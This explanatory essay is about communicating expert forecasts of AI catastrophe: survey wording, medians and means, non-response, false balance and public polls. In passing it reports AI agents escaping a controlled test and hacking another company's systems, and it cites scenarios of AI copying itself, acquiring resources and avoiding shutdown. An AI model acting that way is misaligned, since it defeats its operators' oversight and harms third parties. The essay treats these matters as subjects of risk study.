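# Presenting expert disagreement about AI risk forecasts to students and the public

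## What the disagreement is about and why it is hard to present

Some specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the systems now under development may kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Others think the danger is remote or the idea is confused. Many on both sides express their belief as a number. A risk forecast gives the probability that a defined harm from AI will happen by a stated date or under a stated condition. For example, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A looser term, p(doom), is the informal name for a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which people often quote without a date or a definition.

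### What experts forecast

These forecasts cover four different outcomes. Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Disempowerment leaves people alive but without the power to decide what becomes of them. Researchers use the term existential risk for both extinction and any permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A mass-casualty catastrophe is a disaster in which deaths exceed a threshold that the forecaster has to name, and humanity may recover from it. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways their operators cannot stop or correct. It is more a step towards harm than a harm in itself, and it can be brief and small. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. According to The Straits Times, neither company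 knew at first. A forecaster can think that more episodes of that size are nearly certain and that extinction is very unlikely, without contradiction.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so its probability must be at least as high. An expert who answers 2% to a question about extinction may therefore hold the same view as one who answers 10% to a question about existential catastrophe. Forecasts also depend on the period they cover. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and about 63% over a hundred, so three experts quoted at 1%, 10% and 63% could agree completely. Some forecasts are also conditional on an event. If an expert sees a 50% chance that companies will ever build AI more capable than any human, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no danger from less capable systems, her conditional forecast is 20% and her unconditional forecast is 10%.

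Some of the reported disagreement is probably of this kind, and careful wording would remove it. But much of it would remain, since answers still range from near zero to near certainty when survey teams ask everyone the same question.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to judge because nobody can look up the answer. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about seventy of the hundred days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Insurers price life policies from tables of past deaths. No such table exists for AI catastrophes on the scale in question, because none has happened, and an extinction would leave nobody to record it. Waiting may not help much. Suppose a sceptic gives a 1% chance of catastrophe within ten years, a worried colleague gives 10%, and the ten years pass without one. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the colleague gave it 90%,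 so it favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is far too little to settle the disagreement.

Experts instead rely on argument and partial evidence from trends in what AI systems can do, their behaviour in tests, incidents like the one at OpenAI, and comparisons with other events. They also disagree about which comparisons to use. Someone who treats AI as another new technology starts from a long record in which no invention has wiped out humanity, while someone who compares it to a more capable species meeting a less capable one starts from a much grimmer record. Researchers who still want probabilities use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities when data cannot settle a question. Some also ask superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on past questions rather than their knowledge of the subject.

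### Probability, agreement and evidence strength

A teacher or journalist who reports these forecasts may be telling an audience what probability experts give, how many experts give it, or how strong the evidence for it is. Evidence strength is the amount, quality and consistency of the support for a claim, and it is separate from the probability. A gambler may give 50% to heads on a coin he has seen tossed ten thousand times, and also 50% to either boxer in a match between two unknowns, but he has much evidence only for the coin. Strong evidence can also support a low probability. Astronomers think it very unlikely that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next century, and their evidence includes craters and sky surveys.

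The sentence "Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity" is invented, but similar ones are familiar, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts agree or are sharply divided. If 10% is the average answer from a panel of one hundred experts, all hundred may have answered 10%. Or fifty may have answered 1% and fifty 19%, in which case nobody on the panel believes the average. Or ninety may have answered zero and ten 100%. In this last case, a reporter could also correctly write that 10% of experts think AI will wipe out humanity, which would be false of the other two panels.

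Readers also can't tell from the sentence whether the hundred experts had data, an argument or a hunch. Many will probably assume the experts had solid evidence, because in reports about medicine or engineering they usually do. Even real unanimity would be a weak substitute for evidence. The experts' agreement would add a good deal if they had reached the figure separately, by different routes, but little if they had all taken it from the same two books.

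People can also mistake a statement about evidence for one about probability. They can easily take "There is no strong evidence that AI will wipe out humanity" to mean that the probability is low. But weak evidence does not justify a low estimate or a high one. It is a reason to hold any estimate tentatively and to expect it to change as new facts come in.

Journalists make this kind of mistake with real figures, even when the people surveyed are not experts. In September 2026 the news outlet Politico had the London research firm Public First ask 2,064 American adults online about the risk that AI destroys humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI will almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. An Anadolu Agency story on the poll, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy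 humanity* (2026), ran under the line "About two-thirds of respondents warn of moderate risk". Only about a quarter chose that answer. The line attached the combined share for all three answers to the mildest of them, which hid the 37% who had chosen something worse. A hurried reader could instead overstate the result by reading it as a "63% risk".

### False balance and false consensus

Climate change, an obvious model for explaining expert opinion to the public, fits AI badly. Climate scientists almost unanimously attribute most of the warming since 1950 to human activity, with a few dozen dissenters among tens of thousands. Researchers have measured this agreement several times, by classifying published papers and by polling scientists. Communicators can therefore use a consensus message, a short statement of the share of experts who hold a view, that is both true and informative. But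 this agreement concerns the cause of warming that thermometers have already recorded. A closer parallel to an AI risk forecast is the question of how much damage climate change will have done by 2100, which is more open.

Expert opinion on AI risk lies along a scale, so anyone who wants to report the share of experts holding a view has to choose a threshold. Consider again the panel in which fifty experts answered 1% and fifty answered 19%. A communicator could accurately report that all the experts see at least a 1% chance of extinction, that half see a chance above 5%, or that none puts the chance as high as 20%. An audience would draw quite different conclusions depending on which threshold the communicator chose.

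This leaves room for two opposite errors. One is false balance, which means presenting two positions as closer in support than the evidence or expert opinion makes them. Editors often do this out of a wish to be fair, giving each side equal time even when nearly the whole profession supports one of them. A quarrel may also draw a larger audience. The standard example is a television debate between one climatologist and one climate change denier. Critics similarly said that press coverage of Andrew Wakefield's study of the MMR vaccine gave the impression that the evidence for a link with autism was about as strong as the evidence against it. Psychologists have since tested experimentally how such coverage affects audiences.

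False consensus is the error of presenting experts as agreeing more than they do. A reporter makes this error by writing either "scientists warn that AI will end humanity" or "scientists dismiss AI doom". Psychologists use the term differently, for a person's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views.

Trying to avoid false balance can create a false consensus, and the reverse is also true. If a producer drops a guest to avoid false balance, and a third of the field shares that guest's view, viewers will think experts agree more than they do. A guest added to avoid false consensus may represent hardly anyone. On the cause of climate change, a producer can tell which mistake to worry about by counting the scientists on each side. On AI risk, the count depends on who qualifies as an expert and where one divides the range of forecasts into opposing views. Expert opinion also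 may not match the evidence. Experts might divide evenly when the evidence strongly favors one side, or mostly agree when the evidence is weak. Journalists are usually advised to practice weight-of-evidence reporting, which means presenting opposing views while saying where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies, but they can do this only if someone has already worked out where that is.

### What the public believes and wants

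The people who hear these forecasts already have views. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* from 16 to 18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Most respondents worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and they were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs.

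A week later the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the American population, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to protect the country's workers.

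People who say "too fast" can have many different worries, and the phrase is not a risk forecast. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was people losing their jobs, including him, and then mentioned the film *Terminator* as something people relate to. A science teacher in Utah, who uses AI to prepare assignments, was most worried about its effects on children.

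The choice of answers also matters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same main figure, 63%, from a survey in February. But only 19% told Pew that the pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow, while 16% were not sure, an answer missing from the results that the Associated Press reported. (Pew's sample was larger, with 5,119 adults and a margin of error of 1.6 points, according to its *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026).) Perhaps people without a settled view tend to choose "about right" or "too slow" when they aren't offered "not sure". The comparison cannot prove this, because the polls were seven months apart and news in between could also have changed people's answers.

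Public support for action on AI varies with the remedy proposed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times. When Public First asked about a pause, 48% were in favour and 31% were for carrying on, according to The Blaze. The firm also polled people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. A Ukrainian news report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), puts support for a pause between 45% and 51% across the six countries. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none.

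In the United States the subject seems to be becoming partisan, though not on every question. The same share of right-leaning and left-leaning voters, 17%, told Public First that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. But in a YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the liberal share had risen to 61%, while the conservative share was 44%. Teachers can no longer safely assume, as they could in 2023, that concern is about equally common among the children of both camps' voters.

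None of these figures is evidence about the risk itself. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a comment on the Politico poll, warns against taking majority opinion as a good proxy for reality. Presenting expert forecasts to this audience is also difficult because experts give them in numbers, while Public First's respondents chose among words. One person may use "moderate risk" to mean one in a thousand and another to mean one in three, so a presenter cannot tell from the polls whether an expert's 5% will alarm people or reassure them.

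## What expert forecasts of AI risk say and why they differ

The newest large survey of specialists is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled people who publish AI research. It collected the answers to this survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

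Journalists most often quote the researchers' estimates of the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer, with half the researchers at or above it and half at or below, was 10%. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. The commentator Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since about three quarters gave at least 1%, but the upper quartile is still 25 times the lower one.

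Other organisers have asked other groups related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers that a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave in May and June 2026. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security polled its attendees. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see their peers' reasoning between rounds.

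The table below also includes older figures from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey. A dash marks a figure missing from the published summaries.

| Survey | Who answered | Number (response rate) | Outcome | Date or condition | Median or main result | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
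| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | 1,580 (10%) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | None | 10% | Middle half: 1% to 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | – | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow or rapid | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | – |
| Existential-security summit, February 2026 | Attendees who let the organisers publish their answers | 59 (–) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | Middle half: 14% to 50%; all: 5% to 95% |
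| Svenska Dagbladet, via Omni | Nordic researchers and experts | 50 (–) | Extinction, or comparable permanent loss of control over the future, from AI | Before 2050 | – | From "low" to 60–80% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | International experts on AI and policy | 272 (–) | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years, business as usual | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | – |
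| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and subject experts | 169 (–) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | – |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 survey | Authors at the same six venues | 2,778 (15%) | As in 2024 | None | 5% | 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on wording |

The 10% figures from AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 and from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts under rapid progress are forecasts of different things. AI Impacts set no deadline and included a future in which people survive but are disempowered. The institute counted only deaths, and humanity could recover from a catastrophe of the size it described. Its experts gave 10% on the assumption that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and 2% if AI is still just a capable assistant by then. Neither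 number is the experts' overall estimate of the risk.

Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave 10% or more to most of its risks over five years, but it counted losses above $100 billion even if nobody died. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, it also counted civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The institute's experts gave only 1% to an AI catastrophe by 2030, even under rapid progress, but they were forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, so the two panels may not disagree at all.

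The summit's organisers asked about extinction or disempowerment without mentioning AI, so the 25% estimate includes the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be a bad future. Another found disempowerment hard to define because most people already have little control over their lives.

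### How the choice of experts shapes the answer

None of the 59 summit attendees answered below 5%, while a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents answered 1% or less. Few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so a meeting of people who work on existential risk will almost always produce high estimates. The attendees could still be right. They may have studied the arguments more closely than the average conference author and found them convincing, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The organisers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention.

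Interviews with company insiders have a similar problem. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some people inside the companies are very worried, but they can't show how common that worry is there.

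AI Impacts avoids this by inviting everyone it can reach who published at the chosen venues, whatever they think about risk. But Portfolio notes that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those conferences. Researchers can also publish on machine learning without studying how societies collapse or how a machine might escape control. In 2023 only about one respondent in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

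Superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. In the 2022 tournament, they thought AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about eight times less likely than the AI experts did. Their scepticism seems to be about the very largest catastrophes, because on the 2026 panel the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%. Members of the public gave it only 35%, even though most respondents to the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

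The results of a small survey can depend heavily on a few people. The highest answers in the Svenska Dagbladet survey, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg. Colleagues often discuss such matters with each other, so these may not be three independent judgements. Omni also describes respondents who called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group who said that too little is known to make any estimate. A median of the numerical answers would leave out this third group, whose view is one of the survey's main findings.

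Researchers can also appear more or less worried depending on whether a survey asks them for a probability or for their main concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team explains that it asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still write "deepfakes", because she thinks deepfakes are certain and already here.

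AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its 2024 survey, where 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. So the two surveys conflict much less than their headlines do. A journalist could accurately report that existential risk is not most AI researchers' main worry, and that about half of AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

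### Non-response and AI Impacts' replies

Critics have objected to AI Impacts' surveys for years, mainly because most of the people it invites never answer. Gunther (2023), in *Nej, varannan AI-forskare anser INTE att det är 10 procents risk*, criticized the physicist Max Tegmark's claim in Time magazine that half of AI researchers put the risk of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. Tegmark based this claim on AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Gunther pointed out that AI Impacts had invited 4,271 people, from students to senior researchers, and that 738 had replied. Only 162 had answered the question Tegmark relied on, and 90 of those, about 2% of the people invited, put the risk at 10% or more.

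This criticism combines a weak objection with a strong one. The weak one is that too few respondents answered the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey randomly assigns each respondent only some of the questions, so those who see a given question are a fair sample of everyone who took part. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of less than eight percentage points, which only slightly weakens Gunther's figure of 90 out of 162. In 2023, at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of extinction question, and very few dropped out partway through.

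A strong objection is that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the extinction question in the 2024 survey gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share among everyone invited would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. A bias of this size would make it false to say that half of AI researchers hold this view, but a large minority still would.

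AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller. Its 2023 invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents so that people without strong opinions would have a reason to answer. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and of the pages they could see, only the third mentioned extinction. Some biases also run in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

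AI Impacts also defends its response rate as normal for a survey of this size and notes that O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4%. This argument is weaker, because a normal response rate can still leave a biased sample if the people who don't respond have different views.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked its survey respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This is AI Impacts' best evidence that people with a long-standing interest in the danger didn't produce the result. It doesn't rule out every bias, because researchers who find the whole subject silly might have refused to take part. The answers also weaken the survey as expert testimony, since many of the experts had hardly thought about the matter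 before they gave a number.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the question itself, saying the 2023 survey asked about extinction in a way that promotes the idea. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction. This reply addresses the order of the questions but not their wording. AI Impacts accepts that the wording covers more than extinction, that some respondents seem to have had other disasters in mind, and that reporting the result as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

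It also concedes that experts' answers change with how it frames a question and differ too widely for most of them to be accurate. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. Its detailed defence covers the 2023 survey. The response rate has since fallen from 15% to 10%, so non-response matters at least as much for the newer figures.

### What has changed since 2022

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in 2022 and 2023, and 10% in 2024. Because people usually answer such questions in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% if a fairly small share of them change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share across the three wordings was 51%. The share therefore rose by at most about 13 percentage points, and perhaps by much less.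 Some of the rise could come from a change in who replied.

Researchers' expectations about the speed of progress have moved further. AI Impacts asks them for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio gives the median answer as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expectation of faster progress may be one reason for the higher risk forecasts. Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

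Experts have become more concerned, but they still disagree about what to do. In a 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said a faster pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose the current one. The share choosing a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents were far less divided about AI safety research, with 72% in favour of more.

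It is harder to tell whether the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects have changed their minds, because the 2022 and 2026 forecasts come from different groups answering different questions. The 3% from 2022 is an unconditional probability of extinction from AI. The 2% and 10% from 2026 are probabilities of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and they depend on how fast AI progresses.

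### Why informed people disagree

Differences in wording and selection cannot explain all of the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for other causes through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited eleven people concerned about AI, all specialists in the subject, and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For about eight weeks the participants read background material, debated one another and revised their forecasts.

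At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither side had moved far towards the other. The organisers found little sign that laziness or misunderstanding explained the gap.

They then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the participants' minds. They focused on questions that would resolve by 2030, because the answers could settle part of the dispute fairly soon. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that a leading AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups disagreed far more about the rest of the century than about the next few years.

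The participants differed more on longer-term matters, such as how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field and how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction. The sceptics thought that killing every human would remain very difficult even for an advanced AI, and were more confident that society would respond to warning signs in time. These disagreements seem to have reflected a more general difference in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans is so obviously dangerous that those who call it safe should have to show why.

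The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and widened the outcome to include a great fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So people whose estimates of existential catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred can largely agree that AI may eventually do humanity severe harm. It would therefore be inaccurate for a teacher to say that only one of the groups fears AI.

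Twenty-two people are too few to represent the field, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between them can't be used to estimate how divided experts are in general. Superforecasters were mostly on one side and AI specialists on the other, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from beliefs about AI and how much from the two professions' habits of reasoning.

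For his 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. He found that they fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also asked which AI safety ideas the experts knew. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that better communication should start by explaining them. This would help if unfamiliarity makes people unconcerned. But lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity,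 because a researcher who thinks the danger is far-fetched has little reason to read about it.

Two other results count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and remained near 0.1%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate as the full sample, while those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or only somewhat higher estimates. Explaining the concepts would let more experts argue about the same thing, but they would probably still disagree.

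## How a forecast changes between the expert and the headline

A risk forecast usually passes through several people before it reaches a newspaper reader. Someone words the question, someone else reduces the answers to one figure, an advocate or reporter quotes the figure, and an editor fits it into a headline. Any of these people can change what the number means, even if everyone copies it correctly.

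### How the wording of a question changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about the danger from AI in four ways. Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, its term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts then gave each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

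| Respondents estimated the chance that | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| high-level machine intelligence, if it exists, has an "extremely bad" impact, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

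Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe by any route. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers than those asked about catastrophe in general, perhaps because a particular story is easier to picture than a general category. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of researchers who answered at least 10% was only four percentage points higher in the loss-of-control group, and chance alone could produce that gap in groups of this size.

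The lowest mean came from the question about high-level machine intelligence. Respondents had to assume that such machines exist, which should, if anything, make catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. But they also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them how many other ways things could go. A reporter can therefore correctly cite a mean of either 9% or 19% from the same survey.

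Wording has a still larger effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. Researchers asked about tasks gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2116. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and AI Impacts doesn't know the reason for it. The questions also differed in more than wording, since only the researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The 2024 survey still found a gap of 56 years, according to Portfolio.

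Even asking for a date instead of a probability can change a forecast. When AI Impacts gave researchers a probability and asked for the year, they put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. When it gave them years and asked for the probabilities, their answers put that 50% chance 34 years away.

Experts on forecasting can lose such details too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a warning about wording. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Under the review's definition the gap looks reasonable, so a reader would not see why it is puzzling.

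Surveys are also hard to compare with each other. For a public event at Harvard, researchers used AI Impacts' general question but added the word "unimpeded" and had people choose from ranges instead of writing in a number. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the changes to the question, the self-selected audience and the two years between the surveys among the likely reasons for the difference. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

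### Mean, median and threshold

Suppose ten experts answer the same question about AI catastrophe, and their answers are 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 50%. The median is 3.5%, halfway between the two middle answers, 2% and 5%. The mean is about 10.9%. Four of the experts, or 40%, answered 10% or more.

An editor could accurately run any of these headlines:

- "Typical expert puts risk of AI catastrophe at 3.5%"
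- "Experts put risk of AI catastrophe at 11% on average"
- "Four in ten experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe"

Most readers would find the first mildly worrying and the third alarming, though nothing has changed except the arithmetic.

The three summaries also respond differently when experts change their answers. If the most worried expert moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to 14.9% and the other two figures don't change. If the expert at 10% moves to 9%, the share falls from 40% to 30% while the mean barely changes. The median is the steadiest, but it can hide large changes. It would still be 3.5% if the four most worried experts all answered 99%.

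People often prefer the median because a few extreme answers can't distort it, which makes it a good way to describe a typical expert. Someone who thinks one of the ten experts has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be the one, should instead use the mean, which puts the risk at about 11%. But it is a mistake to present that figure as what experts typically think, since six of the ten gave 5% or less.

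The share of experts who gave "at least" a certain probability can differ from the share who gave "more than" that probability, so the wording needs particular care. In the example, 40% of the experts gave at least 10%, but only 30% gave more than 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* uses both expressions for the same result, with "at least" in the abstract and "greater than" in the body. Only "at least" can be right for the question about loss of control, because the median answer was 10%, so no more than half of the respondents can have answered above 10%.

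Journalists sometimes confuse one summary statistic with another. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, gave the "mean prediction" in the 2023 survey as 5%, but that was the median, and the mean was about three times as high. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* presented the same figure as a shared estimate, reporting that "according to over 1,500" researchers there is a 5% chance of human extinction. Nearly half of those researchers had answered 10% or more, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

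### A share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler error in November 2025, when it published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It had shown the panelists three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts predicted, on average, that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, but the institute reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of that scenario.

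The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that the panelists had forecast a share of votes, which is not a probability. A candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Pew Research Center describes an experiment in which people who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more confident about the result than people who saw only her expected share of the vote.

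The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), who credits Yarrow Bouchard with catching the mistake, works out how far apart the numbers can be. The following example is adapted from that post. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% of them to call progress rapid anyway. The institute scores forecasts by the square of the error, so her best answer is the weighted average of the two shares:

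0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If the institute scored by the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks that share is the more likely one, though her belief about AI would still be 23%.

Few panelists probably did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one participating superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The institute's footnote described yet another question, about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so it is unclear exactly what the 23% measures.

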